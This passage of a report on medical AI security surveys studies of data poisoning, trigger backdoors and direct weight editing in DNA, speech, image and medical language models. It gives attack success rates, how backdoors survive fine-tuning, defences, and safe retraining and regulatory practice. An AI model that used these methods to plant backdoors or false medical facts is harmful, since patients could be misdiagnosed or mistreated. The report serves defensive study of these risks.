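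Joe and colleagues also tried to restrict the attack to patients weighing more than 80 kg. When they poisoned only those patients' records, the trigger worked on lighter patients too. They then added records of lighter patients with the same mask but correct labels, which largely confined the attack to the heavier group. The attack also became weaker against two of the four models when the aim was to hide deaths.

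A developer can remove this attack route by leaving out the mask, but this makes the model somewhat less accurate. Joe and colleagues acknowledge that their attack may be much less effective against models that don't use a mask.

### Triggers in DNA models

Some models learn from DNA much as language models learn from text, by predicting which letters come next. Researchers are considering these models for medical tasks such as judging whether a genetic variant is harmful. People can't read DNA as they read a sentence, so a reviewer is unlikely to spot a poisoned sequence by eye.

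In *Poisoning the Genome*, Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) planted backdoors in two models that process DNA, during the models' initial training. One was a small version of Evo 2, which has 100 million weights and processes one letter at a time. The other, from the GENERator family, has 800 million weights and processes blocks of six letters. To make the poisoned examples, the researchers inserted a short trigger sequence into stretches of real DNA, followed by a fixed text that the model was to learn to produce. In most tests, this text was about 1,000 repetitions of the letter A.

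They tried three triggers on each model: a TATA box, which occurs near the start of many genes; a binding site for CTCF, a protein that helps organise DNA; and an artificial sequence that occurs in none of the training genomes. Five of the six combinations of model and trigger worked. The triggers had no effect until about 0.35% of the training data was poisoned, and by 1% the models produced the attacker's text after more than nine in ten triggers. On DNA without the trigger, the poisoned models predicted as well as clean ones.

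The Evo 2 model was trained on about 2.9 million stretches of DNA, so 1% is about 29,000, more than a hundred times the 250 documents that were enough to poison Souly and colleagues' text models. The percentages are not firm thresholds, because the researchers gradually increased the share of poisoned data during a single training run and tested the model along the way, so a higher share always coincided with more training.

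The combination that failed was the TATA-box trigger in GENERator. In the model's six-letter blocks, this trigger ends in ATATAT, the third most common block in the training data. ATATAT occurs there about 31 million times, against about 27,000 poisoned examples. In clean data, AAAAAA, the first block of the attacker's text, follows ATATAT 0.16% of the time, or roughly 50,000 times. Adding the 27,000 poisoned cases would raise that share to about 0.25%. The poisoned model gave AAAAAA a median probability of 0.21%, close to that estimate. For the two triggers that worked in GENERator, the first block of the attacker's text had a median probability above 99%.

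The frequency of the last block alone doesn't explain those successes, because natural examples of their last blocks also outnumbered the poisoned ones by more than 200 to one. Koilakos and colleagues found that the model's prediction depended more evenly on all the blocks of these triggers, and the whole sequence was rare even where its last block was not. The rarity of the whole sequence is a plausible explanation, but it rests on one failure. The failed trigger was also the shortest, with two blocks where the others had three and four, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of length from that of rarity.

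The researchers also planted a backdoor by fine-tuning the full Evo 2 model, which has about 6.6 billion weights. They used 50,000 stretches of DNA around variants listed in ClinVar, a public database that laboratories consult when interpreting patients' genetic tests. The table shows how often the model then wrote only the letter A.

| Poisoned stretches, of 50,000 | After the exact trigger | After a natural near-match | Without a trigger |
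|---|---|---|---|
| 860 (1.7%) | 11.8% | About 0% | 0% |
| 1,720 (3.4%) | 76.0% | About 0% | 0% |
| 3,439 (6.9%) | 91.4% | 5.2% | 0% |
| 17,196 (34.4%) | 99.6% | 32.0% | 0% |

Heavier poisoning made the backdoor more reliable but less precise, since it began to respond to unaltered natural sequences. Backdoors in the models poisoned during initial training were also imprecise. After the researchers changed one letter of the CTCF or artificial trigger at random, it still worked between 26% and 86% of the time. A patient's ordinary genetic variation might therefore set off such a backdoor. This could harm patients the attacker never intended to target, but it also gives a tester more chances of finding the backdoor by accident.

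Anyone who saw one letter repeated a thousand times in the output would know that something was wrong. The experiments show that an attacker can plant the behaviour, but they do not show that it would mislead a clinician.

In the study's most clinically relevant experiment, the researchers used no trigger. They flipped the labels of variants in one region of BRCA1, a gene in which harmful variants raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and trained a classifier on the altered data. They measured its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a harmful variant above a harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. Flipping all 1,736 of the region's labels, 48% of the training set, lowered the AUROC for that region from 0.849 to 0.415. Flipping a tenth of them lowered it only to 0.826.

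### Editing the weights directly

Someone with access to the model file can build hidden behaviour into it without poisoning any data. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, inserted false medical facts by changing the weights of already trained language models.

Their method relies on a finding about how these models store facts. Inside the model, a list of numbers *k* represents a subject, such as insulin. One layer multiplies *k* by a matrix of weights *W* and obtains another list, *v*, which represents what the model associates with the subject, such as treating high blood sugar. The attacker looks for a new matrix *W′* for which

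*W′k* = *v′*, the false association, and

*W′j* ≈ *Wj* for the numbers *j* that represent any unrelated subject.

These conditions have the same form as the two that define a backdoor. The model should change its answer on the chosen subject and nowhere else.

Han and colleagues taught models false statements by changing one matrix, about 1.1% of a model's weights. They tested 1,025 such statements on models with 6 to 8 billion weights. On average, the correct answer became less probable and the false one much more probable, even when they reworded the question. One model, taught that the blood-pressure drug nitroprusside treats high blood sugar, repeated the claim in several contexts.

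Answers to unrelated questions changed little. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, stayed the same after the attack. This is a weak test because one false fact would hardly affect an average over a large amount of text. Testing the model on the subject of the attack can reveal changes that a general measure misses. Han and colleagues wrote false statements related to 1,048 questions from US medical licensing exams and used them to alter Meta's Llama-3 8B. The altered model answered 36.0% of the questions differently from the original model, though the changed answers were not necessarily all wrong.

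A language model generated the test statements and questions. A doctor with 12 years' experience checked 50 of the entries and found 47 consistent with the intended false fact, two nearly consistent and one inconsistent. Han and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to larger models.

Editing a model's weights directly leaves no trace in the training data, so screening the data can't find it. The edit does change the hash of the weights file, so a hospital or manufacturer can detect it by comparing that hash with one from a trustworthy original. An attacker inside the company who edits the weights before anyone records a hash would escape this check.

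### A hidden response used to prove ownership

A company may want a hidden response in its own model so that it can test whether a competitor has copied it. The company sends the competitor's model a triggered image and checks for the response. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *StealthMark*, built such a response into segmentation models, which outline structures such as heart chambers or polyps. They did this by training the models with triggered images rather than editing the weights by hand.

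A segmentation model gives each pixel a probability of belonging to the structure, and software draws the outline around the pixels above a threshold. Yu and colleagues trained the model to give background pixels a probability of 0.05 instead of 0 when an image contains the trigger. Both values are well below a threshold such as 0.5, so the outline stays the same. A small program can detect the difference in the probabilities, and the owner's software then displays a QR code. The method fails if the suspected copy of the model returns only outlines.

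The mark did much less harm than a conventional backdoor used for the same purpose. In one test on colonoscopy images, with a coloured patch as the trigger, a clean model's outlines had a Dice coefficient of 0.91. The coefficient was also 0.91 with the mark, but 0.55 with a conventional backdoor. A real backdoor would probably do less damage than this, because half of the training images in the test contained the trigger, far more than an attacker could usually arrange.

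The mark was less reliable than the paper's summary suggests. Yu and colleagues state that detection consistently succeeded more than 95% of the time with SAM, one of their five models, but their detailed results include 86.0% on retinal photographs and 76.7% on colonoscopy images when the trigger was a black edge. Another model, Trans-UNet, scored between 49.8% and 61.2% on colonoscopy images. Chance appears to be about 50%, because the score fell to 50.7% when the researchers weakened the mark until it was almost absent.

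Colonoscopy images often already contain black edges, labels and coloured patches. When the trigger was a black edge, the detector raised false alarms on 43% to 56% of clean images, depending on the model. When the trigger was text, the rate was 24% for one model and almost zero for SAM. (The printed figure for SAM, 0.0012%, can't be right, since one false alarm among 798 test images would be 0.13%.) If an attacker used a trigger this common, the backdoor would cause errors on ordinary images, and ordinary testing would probably expose them.

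Further training also weakened the mark. After Yu and colleagues fine-tuned SAM on a quarter of the original training data, detection fell from 98.2% to 72.1%. If chance is 50%, the mark lost more than half its advantage over guessing. A manufacturer that uses such a mark should tell reviewers about it, because a search for hostile backdoors could also find it.

### Who supplies the trigger

The main practical objection to backdoors is that someone has to put the trigger into a patient's input. An intruder who can add a pattern to a scan in the archive can usually replace the scan, or change the result, without having planted a backdoor months earlier. With a backdoor, the altered scan still looks like the right patient, and the wrong answer comes from the approved device. These are modest gains for the trouble of planting one, so the objection is largely right for digital triggers.

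It applies less strongly to physical triggers, such as an object on the patient's chest. As a hypothetical example, a patient could deliberately wear such an object to get a false diagnosis for an insurance claim.

| Trigger | Who can supply it | When it could go off by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Altered pixels or frequencies | Someone who can change the image file | When ordinary images contain similar marks |
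| Object in the picture | The patient or the radiographer | When other patients wear something similar |
| Pattern of missing measurements | Someone who can add and delete entries in the record | Almost never, with 816 cells |
| Subject of a question, after an edit to the weights | Any clinician who asks about it | Every time someone asks |
| Signature of a scanner | The scanner, in every image it makes | Every time the hospital uses that scanner |

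In the bottom two rows, the attacker needs no access after release because ordinary use supplies the trigger, but the attacker loses control over which patients are affected. If the trigger is a natural feature found in a share *q* of all patients, every one of them is exposed to the error, and about the same share of cases in a representative test set will contain the trigger. For example, if one scanner produced 2% of all images, about 19 of the 949 cases in Annalise's pneumothorax test would come from it.

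But a test set may not be representative. If it contains no images from the affected scanner, *q* is zero in the test and the error stays hidden. Annalise uses separate hospitals for testing, so its tests would miss an error that occurs only on a scanner at a hospital that supplied training data.

### Scanner signatures as accidental and planted shortcuts

Models can recognise individual scanners, even those of the same type. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) examines photoacoustic imaging, in which laser pulses make tissue give off ultrasound that the device turns into an image. The study found differences in noise, laser energy and damaged sensors between four machines of the same type.

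They then took images of 295 people, with and without peripheral artery disease (narrowed arteries in the legs), from two of the machines. Even after extensive correction of the known differences, a neural network could tell which machine had made an image, with an AUROC of 1.0. Given only a 3 by 3 millimetre patch at a single wavelength, the network still reached an AUROC of 0.74.

A model can learn to treat the scanning machine as a sign of disease when one machine has scanned more of the sick patients. The researchers selected training sets with different degrees of correlation between machine and disease. In a set with equal numbers of sick and healthy people and equal use of both machines, a correlation of 0.5 means that 75% of the people scanned on one machine are sick, compared with 25% on the other. A model trained at this level did well on test data with the same imbalance, but its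 performance fell steadily as the imbalance shrank or reversed. It tended to label patients scanned on one machine as sick and those scanned on the other as healthy. Some bias was evident even at a correlation of 0.25, where the shares of sick people are 62.5% and 37.5%. At a correlation of 1, the model's answer depended only on the machine.

The machine was also much easier to recognise than the disease, for which the AUROC was about 0.77. A model may be less likely to learn a shortcut where the disease is obvious or the machines are more alike. The two machines were different versions of the same product, so some of the difference between them may come from the version rather than the individual device.

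The bias in this study came from the mix of patients scanned on each machine, not from an attack. All the images were genuine and all the labels were correct. The result is a shortcut that hospitals can create by accident, for example by scanning healthy volunteers on a research machine and patients in the clinic.

An attacker could exploit the same weakness to plant a shortcut, for example by relabelling sick patients from one scanner as healthy. By the formula in the previous section, correctly labelled sick patients from that scanner would counteract the false labels, so this would be easiest with a scanner that contributed few images. An attacker at a hospital could also send the manufacturer images of only healthy patients from one scanner and take the images of sick patients from other scanners. Every file would then match its original and have a correct label. Bender and colleagues'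 results suggest that this second attack could work if the imbalance were strong enough, but they didn't test either attack.

Whether a shortcut is accidental or planted, the finished model's sensitivity or specificity differs between scanners. The manufacturer has to correct the fault in either case, but it can't tell from the model whether anyone intended it. To find out, it needs the hospital's own list of examinations. If the list shows that 400 sick patients were examined on a scanner and the hospital sent data from none of them, someone or something selected the data, and the hospital should be able to explain how.

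## Retraining a device and adopting outside models

A manufacturer may retrain a locked device because hospitals have bought new scanners, the patient population has changed, or the device misses a certain finding too often. Each retraining cycle has six steps, and an attacker could tamper with any of them.

| Step | What the manufacturer does | What tampering could change |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Obtains recent scans from hospitals or data companies | The images, or the choice of patients |
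| Labelling | Has people or software attach findings | The labels, or the reports that software takes them from |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the current version further on the new cases | The weights, the training code, any outside model |
| Comparison | Runs the old and new versions on the reference test set | The test cases, their labels, the reported scores |
| Approval | Decides whether to release the new version | The file or test report that the approver sees |
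| Release | Packages the model and installs it | The weights or threshold, after approval |

Because fine-tuning starts from the current weights, a new version can inherit an old attack. Suppose poisoned scans entered the training set for version 3, and the manufacturer finds and deletes them while preparing version 5. If it builds version 5 by fine-tuning version 4, the effect of the deleted scans may persist. To be sure of removing that effect, the manufacturer has to train on the cleaned data starting from version 2 or from scratch.

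### When clinicians' answers become the next labels

New scans for retraining often come from hospitals that already use the device, where the radiologist saw its answer before writing the report. If poisoning has taught the device to miss one kind of tumour, it reports no finding and the radiologist may agree. The software that reads the report then labels the scan "healthy", and the hospital supplies it for retraining. The training set gains another false label without any further action by the attacker.

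How often radiologists overrule the device determines whether this loop corrects the error or reinforces it. In an invented example, the device misses 300 of these tumours in a year. If radiologists catch 240, 80% of the new labels are correct. By the formula for poisoned labels, a model trained on these cases alone would give such scans a score of 0.8 and flag them at a threshold of 0.5. If radiologists catch only 120, the score would be 0.4 and the next version would miss the tumours too. Older cases in the training set would shift both scores.

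The manufacturer can measure the problem by asking radiologists to read a random sample of the new scans without seeing the device's answer. If they find the tumour in 5% of the sample and the routine labels show it in 3%, the routine labels probably miss about two in five tumours. Biopsies and later scans provide a further check. Collecting only the cases in which clinicians overruled the device would not help, because it would leave out every error that the clinician and the device both made.

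Some language-model products also learn from how users rate their answers. In one of Abtahi and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, an insider with access to this feedback gradually biases a model's drug recommendations. Their untested estimate is that a hospital would take 6 to 12 months to notice, partly because the change would look like ordinary variation in clinical practice.

### Poisoned answers in the fine-tuning of medical language models

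In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of fine-tuning language models on harmful medical answers. They gave eight models three tasks based on patients' notes: deciding whether to recommend a COVID-19 vaccine, prescribing drugs, and choosing diagnostic tests. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o, several versions of Meta's Llama, and PMC-Llama, a model adapted to medicine.

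The notes came from 1,200 patients in MIMIC-III, 1,000 for training and 200 for testing. For each note and task, the researchers generated a normal answer and a harmful one. The harmful answers argued against the vaccine, added ibuprofen and warfarin (which together raise the risk of bleeding), or ordered a long list of scans. The researchers then compared models fine-tuned on the normal answers with models fine-tuned on the harmful ones.

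| Recommendation | GPT-4o, clean data | GPT-4o, poisoned data | Llama-3.3 70B, clean data | Llama-3.3 70B, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% | 100% | 12.9% |
| Dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| Ultrasound | 49.5% | 97.0% | 36.3% | 100% |
| CT | 75.0% | 92.0% | 73.6% | 97.0% |
| X-ray | 71.5% | 98.0% | 87.6% | 100% |
| MRI | 45.5% | 97.0% | 46.8% | 98.0% |

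The other six models changed in the same direction. The attack also worked on 200 patient summaries from published case reports, which the models had not seen in training.

Yang and colleagues also varied the poisoned share of the fine-tuning data from 0% to 100%. Harmful answers became more common as the share rose. For CT and X-ray they levelled off at about 75%, while for the vaccine and ultrasound they kept increasing. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, found that about 250 documents were enough whatever the size of the training set. The results probably differ because Yang and colleagues' attack has no trigger, so the clean examples counteract the poisoned ones.

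The attack is therefore a greater danger when a manufacturer adopts a model that someone else has fine-tuned than when a few bad records get into its own data. Anyone who tests the right task can also detect it easily. A fall in vaccine recommendations from 99.5% to 20.4% would be obvious from a few dozen notes. Testers need to compare the model with a trusted version of the same model, because recommendation rates vary widely even among untampered models. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-4 recommended the vaccine for every patient and Llama-2 70B for only 8%.

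General medical exams would help much less. Yang and colleagues tested the fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o on three sets of medical questions and described the effect of poisoning as minor or absent. Most of the differences are small. But in the drug task, the score on PubMedQA, which asks about research abstracts, was 67.7% after clean fine-tuning and 61.2% after poisoned fine-tuning. That gap is about three times the standard error of the difference. A manufacturer still could not have taken it as a sign of tampering, because the three clean versions also differed from one another by up to 6.1 points on the same questions.

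The researchers tried two defences. Poisoned fine-tuning left larger values in the added weights of Llama-3.3. Shrinking those values lowered the attack success rate for X-rays from 100% to 72%, but had less effect on the tasks where the attack was strongest. Rewording the input lowered the average attack success rate by about 43 percentage points for GPT-4o and 17 for Llama-3.3. When the attacker had also trained on reworded inputs, rewording lowered the rate by only about 10 points for GPT-4o and raised it by about one point for Llama-3.3.

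### Prompts supplied for medical image models

A hospital or small company can also adapt an outside model without changing its weights. Medical foundation models, trained on large collections of images with captions or reports, can classify a new image by comparing it with a short description of each possible finding. In prompt learning, the developer trains only a small set of numbers that go in front of each description. This set is called a prompt, although nobody types it. Prompts are small and easy to share, so a developer might download one or pay a company to make it.

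In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that contain a backdoor. They used four foundation models, two for chest X-rays and two for tissue slides, and tested each on three datasets. They trained the prompts on 32 images per class, 5% of them poisoned. The trigger consisted of imperceptible noise and a small visible patch in the corner of the image. As with other digital triggers, someone would have to add it to a patient's image.

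Without a defence, the attack success rate was between 82% and 100%. Clean accuracy usually stayed close to that of a clean prompt. The main exception was MedCLIP on X-rays from the MIMIC collection, where it was 47.2%, compared with 58.5% for a clean prompt. The 58.5% figure comes from an earlier study, so some of the gap may reflect differences in set-up.

Prompts made for one model sometimes worked on another. When the researchers moved backdoors made for MedCLIP to BioMedCLIP, the attack success rate fell by less than 10 percentage points, but backdoors made for BioMedCLIP became much weaker on MedCLIP. Between the two tissue models, the result depended on the dataset. On the DigestPath dataset, the backdoor transferred almost perfectly, but clean accuracy dropped substantially, and a buyer who tested the prompt would notice that drop.

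The proposed defence trains a new prompt on a small set of clean images while pushing it away from the suspect prompt. The table lists the results in the same order as the datasets in the second column.

| Model | Datasets | Attack success rate before defence | Attack success rate after defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | X-rays: COVID, RSNA18, MIMIC | 99.6%, 99.5%, 99.1% | 5.1%, 33.4%, 19.2% |
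| BioMedCLIP | X-rays: COVID, RSNA18, MIMIC | 100%, 99.9%, 99.6% | 54.4%, 30.8%, 42.5% |
| PLIP | Tissue: Kather, PanNuke, DigestPath | 98.2%, 96.4%, 96.8% | 21.2%, 46.6%, 36.9% |
| QuiltNet | Tissue: Kather, PanNuke, DigestPath | 95.5%, 90.5%, 82.0% | 66.6%, 51.6%, 66.4% |

The defence mostly preserved clean accuracy, losing at most about six points, and it usually did better than blurring or compressing the images. On QuiltNet, JPEG compression beat it on two of the three datasets. An attack success rate of 66% with the defence applied would be unacceptable in a clinic. Some of the remaining attack successes may be ordinary errors, but the results don't include a clean model's rate for comparison.

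A developer with enough clean images to use this defence could instead discard the supplied prompt and train a new one. This would remove the attacker's prompt but might not make the trigger harmless. The attacker fitted the noise to the foundation model as well as to the prompt, so the noise could still work as an evasion attack. Khan and colleagues' main results don't include the comparison a developer most needs, which is the attack success rate for a prompt trained this way.

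### Whether later clean training removes a backdoor

Many developers fine-tune an outside model on their own data before using it. The simple classifier with the black corner pixel suggests that this won't remove a backdoor, since clean scans leave that pixel's weight unchanged. But deep networks use the same weights for many purposes, so clean training may disturb the backdoor by accident. The size of this effect has varied greatly between experiments.

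In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) at Imperial College London trained speech-to-text models to behave normally except when transcribing one particular person's voice. Ordinary use then triggers the altered behaviour, as with a scanner signature. In one version, the model was trained to add or remove a "not" in that person's sentences, and it did so in 35% of the recordings where this was possible. Such a change in a dictated radiology report could reverse a finding, though the study did not use medical speech.

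The researchers then fine-tuned two backdoored models on clean recordings. Each model was built for two different target speakers, and its backdoor replaced everything those speakers said with a fixed phrase.

| Model and target speaker | Attack success rate before | After clean speech from another collection | After the original collection, without the target | After the original collection, with the target |
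|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium, Dev Patel | 55.4% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Whisper-medium, Naomi Watts | 66.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Dev Patel | 41.8% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Naomi Watts | 50.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 0% |

Almost any clean training removed the backdoor from Whisper, which only transcribes, but Qwen, a language model that also accepts sound, kept much of it. The last column fits the idea that clean examples counteract a backdoor directly when they contain the trigger. A developer may include such examples by chance if the trigger is a natural feature, like a voice or a scanner, but not if it is an artificial pattern.

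In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), backdoors in language models that carry out tasks with other software survived fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples, with attack success rates above 90%. In Yang, Wen and colleagues' *BadBone* (2026), a laboratory study of image models, hidden behaviour became active only after the user had adapted the model to a new task. A clean test result on a downloaded model therefore doesn't show that the adapted version is safe, so the developer has to test that version too.

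Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted a second, known backdoor in a compromised language model and then trained the model to ignore it, hoping to remove the unknown one as well. Over 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor alone erased the first in about 56% of cases. In some of the others, the original trigger began to set off the new backdoor's action. Training the model to ignore the second backdoor brought the original attack's success rate below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. The result is promising, but it comes from one model with 8 billion weights, and anyone who deliberately planted a backdoor in a medical device would need to explain it very carefully to a regulator.

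In all of these studies, the researchers knew the trigger and could measure how much of the backdoor remained. A manufacturer that doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether its model is like Whisper or like Qwen. Clean fine-tuning is worth doing if the device needs it anyway, but it is poor evidence that an untrusted model has become safe. Help Net Security's *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000* also advises adopters to find out where the weights came from and test the model against the original version. Such a test would have raised suspicion, since in the main experiment the backdoor increased Whisper's word error rate on one standard test from 6.7% to 13.2%.

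### One dishonest hospital in federated learning

In federated learning, a central server sends the model's current weights to every participating hospital. Each hospital trains the model on its own patients' data and returns the change in each weight. The server averages the changes, usually giving more influence to hospitals with more cases, and sends out the new weights for another round.

A dishonest hospital, or an intruder in its systems, can poison its local data or alter the update it sends to the server. If the server relies on each hospital to report how many cases it has, a hospital can also gain influence by overstating its count. Abtahi and colleagues point out that privacy protections prevent anyone from inspecting another hospital's data, so it is hard to tell whether an unusual update comes from an attack, a new scanner or an unusual group of patients. They estimate that a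 pathology model poisoned in this way could misclassify rare cancers for more than a year before anyone noticed.

A plain average lets one hospital move a weight as far as it likes by sending a large enough number. Robust averaging replaces it with a calculation that extreme values can't dominate, such as the median (the middle value when sorted). The invented figures below are the changes that five hospitals, counted equally, propose for one weight.

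| Hospital E's behaviour | A | B | C | D | E | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Pushes the weight up | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 5.00 | 1.08 | 0.11 |
| Pushes the weight down | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 | −5.00 | −0.92 | 0.10 |

The median stays between 0.10 and 0.11, the two middle values from the honest hospitals, whatever E sends. The protection is weaker when the honest hospitals' values are further apart. If A to D had sent −0.30, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.60, E could have placed the median anywhere from −0.10 to 0.20, and small shifts in the same direction could add up over many rounds. If three of the five hospitals were dishonest, they could set the median to any value.

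The median can also discard useful information. If E were honest and the only hospital treating a certain rare cancer, its update might look just as extreme, and the model would never learn to recognise the disease. A manufacturer should therefore check how the model performs on rare diseases with and without robust averaging. It should also keep each hospital's updates so that it can investigate later. Some systems encrypt the updates so that the server sees only their total, which protects privacy but makes both precautions much harder.

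### What a predetermined change control plan allows

Manufacturers in the United States generally have to apply to FDA again when a software change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, as McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices* explains. They do not have to apply again for changes that FDA has already reviewed in a predetermined change control plan, such as the one for qXR-Detect.

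A plan has three parts, according to StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*. The first describes the intended changes, such as retraining on scans from a new type of machine. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and test them, and the impact assessment covers their benefits and risks. Any change outside the plan still needs FDA's review. FDA issued the current version of its guidance in August 2025. It covers all three main routes to market, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). The guidance gives recommendations and, as the law firm Knobbe Martens points out, does not itself create legal duties.

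A plan helps security by committing the manufacturer to tests and limits before anyone has seen the new data, so nobody can quietly relax them to get a version released. But FDA doesn't review each new version before release, so the manufacturer's own checks are the last safeguard. Suppose a plan allows yearly retraining as long as sensitivity and specificity both stay above 90%. A version with a backdoor could meet both limits and be released in line with the plan. The protocol should therefore also cover where the new data came from, who may change it, and what would stop a release.

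Using an outside model makes it harder for a manufacturer to tell what has changed in its device. On 18 August 2026, FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that many of these devices rely on another company's foundation model, and that the manufacturer knows little about its training data. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the discussion paper suggests manufacturers may need to monitor the foundation model as well as their own. The discussion paper sets no requirements. If the supplier can update its model remotely, a device's behaviour can change without any action by its manufacturer. A manufacturer can prevent this by insisting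 on a fixed version and treating every replacement as a retraining.

### A safe retraining procedure

Before training starts, the manufacturer should list every change since the last version. For data, the list should give the number of scans added, removed and relabelled from each supplier, who labelled them, and whether the labellers had seen the device's output. An entry might record that hospital B added 12,400 scans and that 310 labels changed from "present" to "absent". The list should also cover changes to the training code, any pretrained model or prompt, and the threshold. Training should not start until someone can explain every entry. The provenance record should hold a hash of every file, and the training program should reject any file that doesn't match its hash.

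People who don't collect the data or train the model should keep the reference test set on a system that the training team can't access. The training team hands over a finished model and receives the results. Whoever controls both the model and the test set can hide a fault in one by altering the other, and even honest developers tend to tune a model to cases they can see. New test cases need their own approval, with labels from people who haven't seen the device's output.

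The manufacturer should then run the new and previous versions on the same cases and compare their answers patient by patient. Suppose both versions miss 25 of 413 patients with pneumothorax. Their sensitivity is identical, but the new version might miss 12 patients the old one caught and catch 12 the old one missed. If 10 of the 12 new misses come from one scanner, the manufacturer should find out why before release, using statistical tests to judge how much could be chance. Abtahi and colleagues propose a similar check, in which radiologists review cases where the current version disagrees with the previous two, but nobody has validated it.

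Comparing a retrained model only with the previous version can miss gradual damage. If each release is allowed to lose one percentage point of sensitivity, five releases can lose five points, so the manufacturer should also compare each version with the first approved one. Neither comparison will reveal a backdoor unless the test cases contain its trigger.

Someone who did not train the model should approve the release, after reading the list of changes and the test results. The approver should digitally sign the hashes of the weights, the threshold, the surrounding software and the test report. The hospital's installation program can then reject a package that differs from the approved one. The signature proves only that the hospital has received the approved files, so the approver still needs to review the release carefully.

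The manufacturer also needs to be able to restore the previous model. It should keep that version complete, with its threshold and software, and rehearse restoring it on a copy of a hospital's system, because an old model may not work with a newer archive or image format. During the rehearsal, it should time the switch and check whether the old version still gives its original answers on the reference test set. The provenance record must show which data each version used, since the previous version may have been trained on the same poisoned scans and the manufacturer may have to go back further. If no clean version exists, the hospital needs a plan for reading scans without the device.

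## Estimating the risk to patients

A manufacturer or hospital has to decide how much effort to put into protecting a device against tampering. A simple way to set out the decision is to multiply two quantities:

expected harm per year = chance of a successful attack in that year × number of patients it would harm

Nobody has good data on the chance of an attack, so an estimate can only be based on who might want to attack, what access they have and what has happened so far. The number of patients an attack would affect is easier to estimate, because a hospital knows how many scans it takes, roughly how many of its patients turn out to be ill, and how its clinicians use the device.

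### Who might attack a device, and why

Chang and colleagues discuss the access and motives of patients, clinicians, suppliers, insurers and criminals. Abtahi and colleagues focus on hospital staff but also consider rivals and states. The table combines both accounts.

| Attacker | Likely access | Possible motive |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Their own medical history, and any data they send from home | To hide a condition that carries a stigma, or move up a surgery waiting list |
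| Clinician | Scans, records and the device's answers | To bill for unnecessary treatment |
| Technician, data analyst or research coordinator | Scans and records that the hospital supplies for training | Personal gain, sabotage of the employer, hostility to a group of patients |
| Supplier of models or cloud training | Training data, sometimes the weights | To extract private data; sabotage by a dishonest employee |
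| Insurer | Little without an accomplice | To pay fewer claims |
| Rival company or hospital | Little without an accomplice | To make a competitor look unreliable |
| Criminal | Whatever an intrusion into a network opens up | Ransom, theft of patient records |
| State | A supplier's systems | To be able to disrupt another country's hospitals in a crisis |

The people with a strong motive to attack a medical device are often not the people who can reach its data. Chang and colleagues suggest that insurers and similar organisations may have the most money to gain from manipulating healthcare AI, but they would probably need help from someone with access to the data. A radiographer has that access but gains nothing when a device misses a stranger's tumour. Abtahi and colleagues regard staff with routine access as the most realistic attackers, because they can add or alter records during their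 normal work. Many people therefore have the opportunity to carry out an attack, but nobody knows how many of them would do so.

Some clinicians commit fraud. Chang and colleagues cite a US case in which the Department of Justice charged 193 people, including 76 doctors, nurse practitioners and other medical professionals, over schemes that caused $1.6 billion in losses. This is evidence of a motive, but also that many easier methods exist that take no knowledge of machine learning, such as billing for supplies that a patient never received.

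Poisoning is also a poor way to get a false result for one particular patient, because altering the scan or editing the report would work better. Poisoning suits someone who wants many errors, doesn't mind which individuals suffer them, and can wait months for the next release. That might be a saboteur, a hostile state, or a company that profits when a device diagnoses slightly fewer people. Such attackers are probably much rarer than people who cheat on a single claim, but they could do far more damage.

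According to Chang and colleagues, security researchers usually treat the supplier of a machine-learning service as "honest but curious", meaning that it may try to read private data but won't tamper with the model. A manufacturer shouldn't assume this, because a dishonest employee or an intruder could tamper with the model even if the supplier is honest.

### Eight hypothetical attacks

Abtahi and colleagues constructed eight scenarios of how an attack on healthcare AI might unfold and rated their confidence in each. None received a high rating, which required direct support from studies relevant to health care. A medium rating required support from similar studies in related fields, and a low rating meant they had to extrapolate with significant uncertainty.

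| System | What the attacker does | Estimated time to discovery | Authors' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray reader | An insider adds 250 to 300 images to a set of a million, so that the model misses pneumonia in certain groups | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Language model that advises on treatment | An insider adds 100 to 200 biased examples to the feedback used to adapt it, so that it favours certain drugs | 6–12 months | Medium |
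| Operating-room scheduler | An insider submits false feedback, so that it favours certain providers | 3–6 months | Medium |
| Pathology model trained by federated learning | One compromised hospital among 20 to 50 sends altered updates, so that the model misclassifies rare cancers | More than 1 year | Medium |
| Software that writes up appointments | Between 200 and 500 recruits attend real appointments and recite scripted histories | More than 1 year, or never | Low |
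| Organ allocation | An insider alters 500 to 1,000 past records, so that the system favours certain transplant centres or patients | 3–5 years | Low |
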